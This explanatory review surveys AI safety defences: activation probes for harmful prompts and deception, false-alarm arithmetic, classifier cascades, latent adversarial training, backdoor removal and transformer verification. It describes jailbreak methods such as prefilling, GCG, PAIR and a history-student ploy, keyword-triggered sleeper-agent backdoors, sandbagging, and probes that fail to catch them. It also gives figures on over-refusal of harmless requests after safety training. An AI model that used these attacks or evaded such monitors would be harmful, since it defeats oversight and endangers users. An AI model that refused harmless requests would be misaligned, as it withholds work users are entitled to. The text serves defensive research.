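Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had found the same weakness in averaging. They compared their probes with separate classifiers, using a measure that concentrates on false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%. A moving-average probe performed better than a classifier that used 2% as much compute as the monitored model, but worse than one that used 9%. A mean probe performed worse than the smallest classifier, which used 0.6%. A copy of the model with only its last layer retrained, sharing all the earlier layers with the original, performed nearly as well as a classifier that used 25%. Some of the test prompts came from attackers who had been targeting other systems, so the comparison doesn't show how the probes would perform against people trying to evade them.

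The probes in both studies check only the prompt, so a single flag can block the very large group of answers the model might have given to it. The flag doesn't show which of those answers would have been harmful, and the probes can't catch a harmful answer to a prompt that looks innocent.

### Several kinds of deception

One name can also cover behaviour that activations represent in several different ways. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) examined this possibility for deception, starting from a probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025. The probe's training examples pair the same factual statement with two instructions, one to pretend to be an honest person and one to pretend to be a deceptive person. The probe is trained to tell from the activations which instruction the model received. Training leaves out the last five tokens of the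 statement so that the probe can't simply learn to recognise whether the statement is true. Natarajan and colleagues say the original study reported an AUROC above 0.96 on tests that included a model hiding insider trading and a model deliberately underperforming in an evaluation.

Natarajan and colleagues applied the same method to Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, and evaluated it on ten collections of honest and deceptive answers. The mean AUROC was 0.689. It reached 0.984 on one collection where the prompt explicitly asked for lies, but only 0.518, little better than guessing, on deliberate underperformance. On a collection where the prompt pressured the model to contradict facts it knew, the AUROC was 0.374. An AUROC below 0.5 means that honest answers tended to score as more deceptive than the lies.

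In one example that suggests why, a prompt told the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson, protect the company's reputation and answer an airline executive's question. The executive asked whether Boeing had known about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes and failed to address them promptly. The model answered truthfully, but the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suspect that the probe was reacting to an honest answer in a role that called for a lie. The probe also flagged many harmless pieces of fiction.

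They then wrote separate pairs of instructions for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and forgery, and trained a probe on each. The best general-purpose probe raised the mean AUROC to 0.721. Choosing the best of the 16 for each collection raised it to 0.797, but this figure is optimistic because they chose the probes after seeing the results. In a fairer test, they generated new examples of each kind of deception and applied the probe designed for that kind. It beat the original probe for 12 of the 16 kinds.

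A probe trained on part of a collection and tested on the rest achieved an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten collections. Deceptive and honest answers within a collection were therefore easy to separate, though the probe could have relied partly on features peculiar to that collection. It was harder to find one direction that worked for all ten.

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, reached a more optimistic conclusion about changes of style. His probes for the Gemma 3 models failed on unfamiliar writing styles after ordinary training, but training on varied styles raised their mean AUROC on unseen styles to 0.979–0.983. He attributes the failures to narrow training data rather than a basic limit of probes. Developers can supply varied styles more easily than varied deception, because they can have a model rewrite the same lie in many styles but may not think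 of every way to deceive. Probes also work only if the model represents the relevant property.

### Rare behaviour and false alarms

Even an accurate probe produces mostly false alarms if the behaviour is rare enough. Suppose a service handles a million conversations, of which 100 are harmful, and its monitor detects 90% of the harmful ones with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The monitor will correctly flag 90 conversations, but it will also flag 0.1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, or about 1,000. Only about one alarm in twelve will be correct, and the monitor will miss ten harmful conversations.

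Test sets can hide this problem because they usually contain far more harmful examples than real traffic does. McKenzie and colleagues, for instance, made half of each test set high-stakes. If half of the million conversations were harmful, the same monitor would produce 450,000 correct alarms and only 500 false ones.

If 100 in a million conversations are harmful, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009% for half of the alarms to be correct. If the harmful conversations were as hard to detect as McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes conversations, a 1% false-positive rate would produce 43 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones.

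Whether this is acceptable depends on how serious the harm is and what happens after an alarm. Blocking 1,000 innocent users to stop 90 harmful conversations might be justified if those conversations are about biological weapons, but not if they contain only mild insults. If an alarm only triggers a closer look, 1,000 false alarms may not be a problem.

### Passing doubtful cases to a larger classifier

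Developers therefore often use a probe as the first of two stages. The probe scores everything with a low threshold, and a slower, more accurate classifier examines only what the probe flags. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues write the average cost of checking harmless text as

total cost = cost of stage one + f × cost of stage two

where f is the share of harmless text that reaches the second stage. They leave harmful text out of the calculation because they assume there is too little of it to affect the total. If the probe costs almost nothing and passes on 5% of harmless text, the whole system costs about a twentieth as much as running the large classifier on everything. In their tests, a moving-average probe as the first stage cut the cost more than tenfold without a significant loss of performance.

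Suppose that, of the same million conversations, the first stage passes on 98 of the 100 harmful ones and 5% of the rest. The second stage then flags 95% of the harmful conversations it receives and 1% of the harmless ones. The larger classifier examines about 50,000 conversations instead of a million, and the system raises 93 correct alarms and about 500 false ones, which is more correct alarms and fewer false ones than the single monitor raises. However, even a perfect second stage would miss the two harmful conversations that the first stage cleared, so an attacker who can reliably fool the first-stage probe doesn't have to fool the larger classifier.

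The example also assumes that the second stage can recognise most of the first stage's mistakes. If both stages made the same mistakes, the second would add nothing. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that, on attempted attacks, their probe's scores agreed less closely with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. So combining a probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers, even though all of them were trained on the same kind of data.

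Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on the probe's score. Prompts below the lower one count as harmless, prompts above the upper one count as attacks, and only those in between go to a language model. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than the probe or Flash alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost of running Flash on every prompt. The margins of error were wide and mostly overlapped, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

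Anthropic's system applies this arrangement at scale. The first version, in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier for prompts and another for answers, both trained on synthetic examples based on a "constitution", a written set of rules about harmful and permissible content. Its 2026 successor, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe, judges each answer together with its prompt, since an answer can look harmless on its own. A linear probe that uses activations from all layers scores every exchange as the model writes. If the score passes a threshold, a separate classifier examines the exchange, and the system uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to stop the answer.

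A probe that judges an answer before it is complete is harder to train. Two answers may start with the same harmless words before one of them goes on to give dangerous instructions. Because the training label applies to the entire exchange, ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% throughout the shared opening. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues instead gave more weight in training to tokens the probe scores as harmful, and very little to tokens it scores as harmless, so the probe can give the shared opening a low score with little penalty. They also averaged scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd token couldn't get a whole answer flagged. The probe stopped more attacks with both changes than with either alone.

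For a month from December 2025, the system ran on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without blocking anything. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system would have refused 0.05%. The paper compares this with the 0.38% reported for the original system, but the improvement is much smaller against the paper's own measurement of 0.073% for the previous generation. The saving in computation is clearer, since the new system needs 3.5% as much as the previous generation. If 100 exchanges in a million were harmful, a refusal rate of 0.05% would mean 500 refusals, at least 400 of them false alarms.

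Paid attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts trying to obtain answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They found one serious weakness, meaning an attack that worked on most of the eight target questions. No attack worked on all eight. This is the lowest rate of serious weaknesses among the systems in the study, but one weakness is too few for a firm ranking. The preceding version, which used a small language model in place of the probe, had five serious weaknesses in 569,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 on average, and one or none about half the time.

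### Why a good ranking doesn't make a valid alarm

A monitor can have a high AUROC and still catch no harmful cases. Suppose every harmful case scores higher than 92 of 100 harmless cases and lower than the other eight. The AUROC is then 0.92. If the developer can accept false alarms on at most five of the 100 harmless cases, the threshold has to be above some of those eight scores, and so above the score of every harmful case.

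*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested a probe on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in the material an AI agent retrieves during a task. An agent built on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, attempted each task ten times. The probe used the agent's activations just after the agent received the malicious instructions to predict whether it would carry them out. It ranked individual attempts with an AUROC of 0.922. Gao also treated the ten attempts at each task as one case, and fixed a threshold in advance that was meant to cause false alarms in no more than 5% of cases. At that threshold, the probe detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instructions at least once.

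Grouping attempts into cases matters because every attempt is another chance for a false alarm. If each harmless attempt independently has a 5% chance of setting off the monitor, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Similarly, if a monitor checks each message in a conversation and has a false-positive rate of 0.1% per message, about 2% of harmless 20-message conversations would set it off. The million conversations in the earlier example would then produce nearly 20,000 false alarms instead of 1,000. Errors within a conversation are probably related, which would lower the figure, but we can't calculate by how much from the per-message rate alone.

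A threshold also needs enough evidence behind it. Suppose a developer sets the threshold at the highest score among m independent harmless cases. The true false-positive rate will exceed 5% only if all m cases came from the lowest-scoring 95% of harmless cases, which has probability 0.95ᵐ. This probability first falls below 5% at m = 59, so the developer needs at least 59 cases to be 95% confident that the false-positive rate is below 5%. A false-positive rate of 0.1% would require about 3,000 cases. In a benchmark of web tasks, Gao had only 23 independent cases for setting thresholds, so the procedure set no threshold and the monitor raised no alarms.

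This calculation assumes that later cases come from the same source as the ones used to set the threshold. That assumption evidently didn't hold on AgentDojo, where thresholds meant to keep the false alarm rate below 10% produced rates of 18.7% for one probe and 20.0% for that probe combined with a text-based monitor.

Gao also re-examined McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes data, on which a combination of a probe and a word-based classifier reached an AUROC of 0.957. With a 5% limit on false positives, the combination detected 64% of high-stakes texts. The actual false-positive rate was only 0.7%, so the threshold was much stricter than the limit required. Gao set the threshold using only 69 harmless cases, and a larger sample might have justified a lower threshold and more detections.

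Gao doesn't conclude that activation monitors fail in general. On the high-stakes data, the word-based classifier alone detected 38% under the same budget, so the probe helped considerably. The AgentDojo experiment used one small model and had two fewer harmful cases than the minimum of 40 he had set. It still shows why developers have to test the actual alarm, with its threshold fixed in advance, on cases like those it will be used on.

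Even when a threshold passes such a test, the result bounds only false alarms. A comparable bound on missed cases would require a sample of independent harmful cases that resemble future ones, and developers may have very few of these if the behaviour is rare.

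## Does training against perturbed activations prevent failures nobody has listed?

A probe needs examples of the behaviour it detects, and developers have none for a failure they haven't thought of. Latent adversarial training (LAT) doesn't need an input that causes the failure. Developers disturb the model's activations directly and adjust its weights, the numbers that training sets, until it behaves well anyway. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this protects a model against attacks and backdoors that its developers don't know about. A backdoor is behaviour implanted in a model to appear only when a trigger is present. The paper acknowledges posts by Christiano and Hubinger, but LAT disturbs the activations with a list of numbers instead of the pseudo-input they proposed.

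### Two objectives that differ in one place

Suppose we split a network in two at some layer. The first part, f, turns an input x into activations f(x), and the second part, g, turns those into an output g(f(x)). Let y be the desired output, and let the loss L be a number that grows as the model's output gets further from y. Adversarial training looks for weights that achieve

minimum over weights of Σ [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L( g(f(x + δ)), y ) ]

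and LAT looks for weights that achieve

minimum over weights of Σ [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L( g(f(x) + δ), y ) ]

δ is the perturbation, ‖δ‖ is its length, ε is the greatest length allowed, and the sum runs over the training examples. In both methods, an adversary looks for the perturbation that maximizes the loss, and training then reduces that worst loss. The methods differ only in where they add δ.

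For an image, x + δ is the same picture with slightly altered pixels. Text has no equivalent, because a small numerical change to the word "bank" doesn't produce another word. Researchers can instead search through replacement tokens, which is slow, or add δ to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens before the first layer. Casper and colleagues perturbed embeddings when they applied adversarial training to text, so in those experiments the two methods differ only in how deep in the network they add the perturbation.

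In training against perturbed activations, the perturbation substitutes for whatever change an unforeseen input might cause in a model's activations. A real attacker is not expected to have access to the activations themselves.

### One training step

*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), which uses LAT as a point of comparison for another defence, gives the settings for a typical training step. Each training example consists of a harmful request, a harmless answer such as a refusal, and a harmful answer. The loss is low when the model finds the harmless answer likely and the harmful one unlikely. One step then works like this:

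1. The program runs the model on the request and adds a perturbation to the embeddings and to the activations at layers 8, 16 and 24.
2. It calculates the gradient, which shows how the loss would respond to a tiny change in each number of the perturbation.
3. It moves the perturbation slightly in the direction that raises the loss. If the perturbation has become longer than 6, the program shrinks it back to that length. This procedure is projected gradient descent, and the program repeats it 16 times without changing the weights.
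4. It leaves the final perturbation in place and updates the weights four times to reduce the loss.

Training consists of 500 such steps. The finished model runs without any perturbation.

### What a radius covers

A model small enough to work out by hand can illustrate the case for perturbing activations. Suppose an activation has two entries, and the rest of the model multiplies them by the weights 3 and 4, adds the results and subtracts 5 to get a score. The model behaves well if the score is positive. A request with the activation (2, 1) scores 6 + 4 − 5 = 5.

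A perturbation δ changes the score by (3, 4) · δ. For a given length, the score falls most when δ points directly opposite to (3, 4). Since (3, 4) has length √(9 + 16) = 5, a perturbation of length r can lower the score by at most 5r. The score starts at 5, so no perturbation shorter than 1 can change its sign. The perturbation (−0.6, −0.8), which has length 1, moves the activation to (1.4, 0.2), where the score is 0.

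This calculation covers every input whose activation is less than 1 away from (2, 1). If a Turkish translation of the request has the activation (1.7, 0.9), its score is 3.7, and nobody has to write the translation to know that the model will handle it correctly. But the calculation doesn't cover an input whose activation is (0, 1), which is 2 away and scores −1.

Many activations within the radius correspond to no input because, as Casper and colleagues note, the mapping from one layer to the next usually can't produce every possible activation. LAT's adversary therefore has more options than a real one, as does the adversary in Christiano's approach to verification. If it makes the model fail with an activation that no text can produce, training will change the model to prevent a failure that could never have happened. A larger radius covers the activations of more real inputs, but also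 more activations that no input can produce.

The argument also depends on a dangerous input producing an activation close to that of some training example. A backdoor's trigger might move the activation a long way, and developers who don't have the trigger can't measure how far.

### Why a failed search proves nothing in a deep network

In the two-number model, the gradient is (3, 4) everywhere, so following it leads straight to the worst perturbation. In a deep network, the gradient changes from point to point, so a search that follows it can miss the worst perturbation.

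Suppose a perturbation is a single number from −1 to 1 and the score at 0 is 5. To the left, the score falls gradually to 4 at −1. To the right, it rises to 6, then drops to −2 at 0.9. A search that starts at 0 and always moves towards a lower score will go left and stop at −1. The lowest score it finds is 4, although a perturbation of 0.9 makes the model fail.

An unsuccessful search therefore doesn't show that no harmful perturbations exist. Proving their absence requires a limit on the score across the entire region, which needs different methods. LAT also trains on a finite set of examples and lowers their total loss, without necessarily making the model behave well on each one. If the weight updates affect layers before the perturbation, they also shift the activations that the search had just explored.

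### Tests on unknown attacks and backdoors

LAT can't prove that a model is safe, so the evidence for it has to come from experiments. Casper and colleagues tested it on three tasks. In each, they implanted eight backdoors in a model and then trained it further on data without the triggers, using adversarial training, LAT or random perturbations of activations. They then measured the model's performance on ordinary data and its response to the triggers. For the two classification tasks, they also measured its performance under kinds of attack that hadn't appeared in training.

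The first task was to classify images. Four of the triggers were small patches pasted onto a picture, and four were natural features that some pictures already contained. The researchers repeated the training with different values of ε and saved the model at several stages. They plotted each version's ordinary accuracy against its accuracy under attack and drew a curve through the versions with the best trade-offs. LAT improved the area under this curve 68% more than adversarial training did, both for 18 kinds of unfamiliar attack and for patch backdoors, but only 1.5% more for natural-feature backdoors. Adversarial training left most versions more vulnerable to the unfamiliar attacks than before.

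LAT had much less of an advantage on text. The second task used data from Ziegler and colleagues, and a classifier had to decide whether a text describes an injury to a person. LAT improved the area for handwritten attacks by 1.1% more than adversarial training did, and the area for backdoors by 1.0% more.

The third task was to generate text with Llama-2-7B-chat. The model had learned to follow each trigger, a keyword such as "alpha", with a particular nonsensical sentence. LAT removed these backdoors more effectively than adversarial training when Casper and colleagues trained the model on Anthropic's collection of preferred and rejected answers, but less effectively when they used BeaverTails, a collection of harmful and harmless answers.

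Some runs even made the model more likely to produce the nonsense after a backdoor's trigger. This happened with all three methods, under certain settings and at certain stages of training. The researchers could see it because they had implanted the triggers themselves. Developers who didn't know the trigger would have no direct way to notice that their training was making the problem worse.

LAT was also harder to set up than adversarial training. Casper and colleagues chose the layer by trying several and comparing both ordinary performance and robustness. In the injury classifier, layer 3 of 24 worked best. A defender can't measure robustness to an unknown failure, so they would have to hope that the best layer for known failures is also the best for unknown ones. Casper and colleagues also say that the perturbation size is difficult to interpret or to choose in a principled way.

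### Aiming the perturbation at a known harm

The adversary in these experiments only pushed the model away from the desired output. For a chatbot that should refuse a request, any other response would do, including gibberish. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the adversary a target, a harmful answer ỹ that it tries to make the model produce:

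minimum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L( g(f(x) + δ), ỹ )

For jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, the adversary's loss has two terms:

adversary's loss = −log P(harmful answer) − log(1 − P(refusal))

The first term rewards the adversary for making the harmful answer likely, and the second for making the refusal unlikely. Training then uses the same formula with the two answers swapped. Suppose the perturbation gives the harmful answer a probability of 0.6 and the refusal 0.3. The training loss is −log 0.3 − log 0.4, or about 2.1. If the weight updates change these probabilities to 0.05 and 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.16. Sheshadri and colleagues also trained the model on harmless requests without perturbations, so that it wouldn't lose its general abilities or learn to refuse everything.

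The tests used Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct and six kinds of attack. Training used only plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak prompts. In a prefilling attack, where the attacker writes the start of the model's answer, the success rate was 48.8% for the original model, 13.5% after ordinary refusal training, and 6.8% after refusal training with perturbed embeddings and activations. For PAIR, in which a second model repeatedly rewrites the request, the rates in the same order were 8.9%, 14.3% and 3.3%. For GCG, which uses gradients to find a string of tokens to append to the request, they were 19.7%, 3.9% and 0.9%. The score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 63.9% after ordinary refusal training and 61.3% with the perturbations. Because this comparison perturbed embeddings and deeper layers together, it doesn't show how much the deeper perturbations contributed.

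Replacing the targeted adversary with an untargeted one gave similar or slightly worse protection against most attacks, but much worse protection against prefilling and GCG. On a Llama 2 model, R2D2, a form of adversarial training that searches for actual attack text, needed more than 700 times as many forward and backward passes as targeted LAT. The LAT-trained model did as well as or better than the R2D2-trained model on all but one measure.

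These success rates depend heavily on the automated grader. PAIR's success rate against the original Llama 3 was 8.9% under the grader used for the figures above and 54% under a second grader. Although the first grader's figure was lower, Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that, in some cases, most of the attacks it counted as successful were really failures. Both graders ranked the training methods similarly, so the comparison between methods is more reliable than any single rate. The trained model also remained open to simple attacks. In one that worked, the user posed as a history student, asked about the history of Molotov cocktails, and then asked how to make one.

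### Backdoors with unknown triggers

Developers can't include a trigger they don't know about in adversarial training. In 2024, Hubinger and other researchers trained a "sleeper agent", a model that behaved harmfully when its prompt indicated that the year was 2024. They found that adversarial training could even strengthen this backdoor.

Sheshadri and colleagues tried to remove backdoors from five models built for a competition. A keyword made each model give helpful answers to harmful requests. The researchers trained the models, with and without LAT, to prefer harmless answers to harmful ones, and never used the keywords. Their harmful examples came from a separate collection, so they knew roughly what kind of behaviour to remove. A separate model then scored the answers, giving safer ones higher scores. The table gives its average scores for three of the five models.

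| Keyword | Before training, with keyword | Ordinary training, with keyword | LAT, with keyword | LAT, without keyword |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.92 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 3.95 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 4.01 |

LAT did much better than ordinary training, which strengthened the backdoor in one of the other two models. However, the keyword still lowered the safety score after LAT, by almost four points for "ILoveAppleJuice". Training on another team's guesses at the keywords raised the scores a little further, to 0.69 for that keyword.

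The experiment is too narrow to support the paper's suggestion that LAT solves the sleeper-agent problem. All five backdoors had keyword triggers and the same kind of harmful response, and every model had fewer than 10 billion parameters. The method worked without the trigger, but the adversary needed examples of the harm. If a backdoor caused behavior that developers hadn't thought to include in those examples, nothing would direct the adversary toward it.

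*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a different way to remove backdoors without knowing their triggers. The developer implants a second backdoor, with a known trigger and a harmless response, to displace the unknown one, then trains the model to drop the second backdoor too. In 115 experiments on AI agents, the first stage erased about 56% of the original backdoors and the second stage removed almost all the rest. When an agent had up to four backdoors at once, the first stage erased only about 36%. Removing one known member of such a group also eliminated 52 of 60 others (87%).

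### Knowledge that training can bring back

LAT might remove a harmful ability or only make it harder to reach. Sheshadri and colleagues tested this by making models forget material and then trying to restore it. They used WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about potentially dangerous biology and computer security. The original model, Zephyr-7B, answered 62.5% of the biology questions correctly. A standard unlearning method reduced this to 37.4%, and adding LAT reduced it to 26.9%, close to the 25% expected from random guessing.

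The researchers then trained the models on two examples of the unlearned material for up to 20 rounds. The score rose to 63.0% without LAT, slightly above the original, and to 55.4% with it. Averaged over two unlearning methods and both subjects, this retraining restored 74.7% of the lost performance without LAT and 59.9% with it. Two examples can't teach a model most of the biology on a test, so much of the knowledge must have survived the unlearning. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can retrain it this way, but the ability to send prompts isn't enough.

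The researchers also tested whether forgetting carried over to new wordings. They trained models to forget the Harry Potter books, then questioned them in Spanish as well as English. In Spanish, the original Llama-2-7B-chat scored 0.683 on a measure of familiarity with the books. Unlearning reduced this to 0.038 without LAT and 0.012 with it. Unlearning without LAT thus already generalised well to a second language, and LAT improved on it slightly.

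### Rerouting harmful representations

Another approach changes a model's harmful representations directly, without training against an adversary. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), Zou, Phan and colleagues trained a model so that its activations during harmful output no longer point in the same direction as the original model's, while its activations on harmless text stay much the same. They called this representation rerouting. The model's output becomes incoherent partway through a harmful answer, whatever the prompt. They also reported high robustness against attackers who could add perturbations of any size to the embeddings.

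Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, made a few simple changes to such an attack and succeeded every time. He cautions that the result may not carry over to attackers who can only type text. Still, it shows how easily researchers can conclude that a model is robust when their search for attacks was too weak. LAT carries the same risk because it trains models on perturbations found by the same kind of search.

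### Covering more kinds of harmful answer

Chen, Wang and colleagues argue in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment* (October 2026) that earlier forms of latent adversarial training train a model against too narrow a range of behaviour. A targeted adversary pushes the model towards one fixed harmful answer at a time, usually one that simply complies with the request. Real jailbreaks also lead models to give harmful answers as role play, hypothetical scenarios, code or text in another language.

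Their adversary has no target answer. It searches for 64 directions in activation space at once, as follows:

1. It adds each direction, multiplied by a fixed strength, to the activations of every token at layer 10.
2. It measures how far this shifts the activations at layer 20, where Chen and colleagues expect the model's decisions about how to respond to have formed.
3. It averages each direction's shift over eight harmful requests. If a direction shifts different requests in different ways, the shifts partly cancel out and the average is short.
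4. It adjusts all 64 directions to increase the nuclear norm of the table of average shifts. The nuclear norm is the sum of the table's singular values, which measure how far the shifts extend along a set of perpendicular directions.

The nuclear norm rewards shifts that are both long and different from one another. Two shifts of length 3 have a nuclear norm of 6 if they are perpendicular, but only about 4.2 if they are identical. Training then teaches the model to refuse harmful requests under all 64 directions while treating harmless requests as the original model did.

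To measure the variety of the answers that the adversary produced, Chen and colleagues collected one answer to the same request for each direction and grouped answers with similar meanings. If p is the share of answers in a group, the semantic entropy is

H = −Σ p log p

Semantic entropy, calculated with natural logarithms, is 0 if all the answers fall into one group, about 0.69 if they are split evenly between two, and about 1.39 if they are split evenly among four. In one recorded search, the harmful answers' entropy rose from 0.07 to 0.70 in nine updates, while the share of answers that were harmful rose from 17% to 67%. So the 64 directions produced about as much variety per request as two equally common kinds of harmful answer. This is a clear improvement on the starting point, but semantic entropy measures variety only among the answers the adversary found, so it can't be used to estimate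 what share of all possible harmful behaviour they represent.

Chen and colleagues tested three open models against seven kinds of jailbreak. An automated grader scored how harmful the answers were, and the table gives these scores on a scale from 0 to 100. The average over the seven attacks is calculated from their results. CodeChameleon is an attack that disguises a request as a programming task. The last column gives the share of harmless but sensitive-sounding requests that the model refused.

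| Model | Training | Average harm score | Harm score for CodeChameleon | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 29.4 | 23.3 | 5.6% |
| | Targeted LAT | 10.2 | 19.9 | 21.5% |
| | Target-free LAT | 4.1 | 6.3 | 12.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 15.7 | 22.3 | 10.0% |
| | Targeted LAT | 6.6 | 19.2 | 38.4% |
| | Target-free LAT | 4.2 | 8.3 | 19.5% |
| Mistral-7B | None | 50.8 | 25.9 | 1.2% |
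| | Targeted LAT | 12.7 | 22.8 | 4.7% |
| | Target-free LAT | 5.3 | 8.9 | 4.2% |

Targeted LAT greatly reduced the average harm score but had little effect on the CodeChameleon attack, which supports the criticism of the method. Target-free LAT reduced the CodeChameleon score by about two thirds. Chen and colleagues found that some of their directions led models to answer in code, though they had not designed the adversary to produce that behavior. Target-free LAT still left a harm score above 11 on Qwen and Mistral for TAP, an attack in which another model keeps rewriting the request. It also made all three models refuse more harmless requests.

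They attribute the improvement to the variety of the directions. In a supporting experiment, training with the 64 most dissimilar of 512 directions protected Qwen as well as training with all 512, and better than training with a single targeted direction. This shows that 64 varied directions are enough for the attacks they tested. To show that variety matters more than number, they would also need a comparison with 64 similar directions, which they don't report.

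Protection also depended on the strength of the perturbation, and on Qwen it was best at 15. Above that, the adversary's answers became more varied but less harmful, and the trained model refused more harmless requests. Chen and colleagues conclude that stronger perturbations push the activations outside the range the model normally uses, which is how the problem with a large radius appears in practice. They used a strength of only 1.5 for Llama and Mistral, so a value that suits one model won't necessarily suit another.

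The method is target-free only in that nobody writes the harmful answers. Developers still have to supply harmful requests, and Chen and colleagues used 1,000. They describe their set of directions as a finite, local approximation to the behaviour that real jailbreaks cause, and they expect that behaviour to follow more complicated shapes in activation space than straight lines.

### Cheaper training, and attacks that land outside the radius

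In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (July 2026), He, Lin and colleagues estimate that an eight-step search for perturbations takes about two thirds of LAT's computation. They propose two ways to reduce the computation. First, they run the search on a smaller copy of the model, made by removing, from certain parts of each layer, the quarter of the neurons that matter least to the loss. Second, they keep the model's weights fixed and train only a small correction to the activations at one layer. Because the correction is low-rank, it can change an activation in only a few directions, 64 in their main experiments.

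Together these changes reduced the computation per step by 29.6% on average, but made the models somewhat less robust. He and colleagues tested only classifiers, including one based on Llama-3.1-8B that labelled film reviews as positive or negative. GCG attacks changed the label in 97% of cases without a defence, 2% after standard LAT and 15% after the modified version.

Their experiments also show that a defence has to cover enough tokens. Against Pythia-1.4B, a smaller model, GCG succeeded 61% of the time when the correction applied only to the last token of a review, and 26% when it applied to the last 20. He and colleagues prove that correcting only the last token is generally insufficient, because later attention steps can bring information from the other attacked tokens back into it.

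The table compares the success rates of GCG on three tasks with Pythia-1.4B.

| Task | No defence | R2D2 (trains on attack text) | Standard LAT | Low-rank LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 97% | 19% | 14% | 33% |
| Spam detection | 96% | 11% | 29% | 8% |
| Password matching | 92% | 4% | 88% | 52% |

On the password task, standard LAT gave almost no protection. Inputs in this task are only 12 to 20 tokens long and GCG appends another ten, so the attack changes a much larger share of the input than it does in a film review. He and colleagues suggest that LAT transfers poorly to attacks that change this much of the input. LAT probably does poorly here because the attacked inputs produce activations well outside the radius used in training, and good behaviour within that radius offers no protection beyond it. R2D2, which trained on concrete attack text of the same kind, reduced the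 attack's success rate to 4%.

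## Can a region of activation space be proved safe?

A proof about a region of activation space needs a limit on the model's score that holds at every point in the region. A search can't supply this limit. A program called a verifier can, by calculating how the network transforms the region as a whole instead of checking its infinitely many points one at a time. The proof therefore also covers the activations of texts that nobody has written.

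### Passing a region through a network

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, replaces every number in the network's calculation with a range. Suppose two inputs a and b can each lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the first layer computes

u = a + b  and  v = a − b

Then u lies between 0 and 2, and v lies between −1 and 1. The verifier uses these ranges to compute the next layer's ranges, and repeats this through the final layer. If the whole range of the final score is above the threshold, the network behaves well for every possible a and b.

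The computed ranges always contain the true ones, but they can be much too wide. Suppose the second layer computes u − v. This equals 2b, so it lies between 0 and 2. The interval calculation subtracts the highest v from the lowest u to get −1, and the lowest v from the highest u to get 3. But u and v depend on the same two inputs, so they can't reach those extremes together. If each further layer again takes the sum and difference of the two numbers before it, the computed range doubles in width relative to the true one every two layers, and after 20 layers it is about 1,000 times as wide.

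In *NLP verification*, a study of how to apply such proofs to text, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) say that interval bounds typically can't prove anything useful about robustness in networks with more than about ten layers; Llama-3.1-8B has 32. When the bounds are too loose, the verifier may report a possible failure in a network that has none. Its proofs are sound, but failing to find one doesn't show whether the network is robust. Complete verifiers give a definite answer, but the time they need can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

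With linear bounds, the verifier stores each limit as a formula in a and b, so it can subtract a − b from a + b, get 2b and find the exact range. The bounds stay exact only while the network adds, subtracts and multiplies by fixed weights. Many networks also use the ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and its graph has a bend. If its input x lies between −1 and 1, the best straight line above the graph is (x + 1)/2. At x = 0 this line gives a limit of 0.5, although the ReLU's output is 0. Each such approximation adds error, which carries into later layers.

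### Why attention makes the bounds loose

Attention also makes transformers harder to verify. To set how much a token draws on an earlier one, the model computes a list of numbers called a query for the current token and another called a key for the earlier token. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products to get a score. When the activations can vary, the query and key both vary, and no linear formula describes the products of their entries exactly.

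Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, work on bounding these products. Suppose a query entry q lies between 1 and 3 and a key entry k lies between 2 and 4. Two linear formulas are never below the product:

qk ≤ 4q + k − 4

qk ≤ 2q + 3k − 6

When q is 3 and k is 2, the product is 6. The first formula gives 10 and the second gives 6. When q is 1 and k is 4, the product is 4, and the formulas give 4 and 8. The earlier verifier that Liu and colleagues wanted to improve always used the first kind of formula. Taking the smaller value would be better, but the result has a bend, and tracking every combination of bends would take exponentially more time. Liu and colleagues rewrite the smaller value using a ReLU so that they can apply existing methods for approximating ReLUs.

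Their method gave clearly tighter results on most of 1,400 verification tasks. Each task was to find how far the numbers representing some of a sentence's words could move before a classifier might change its judgement of whether the sentence was positive or negative. The ten classifiers were all small, and included TinyBERT, a compressed language model. Liu and colleagues describe transformer verification as still at a very early stage.

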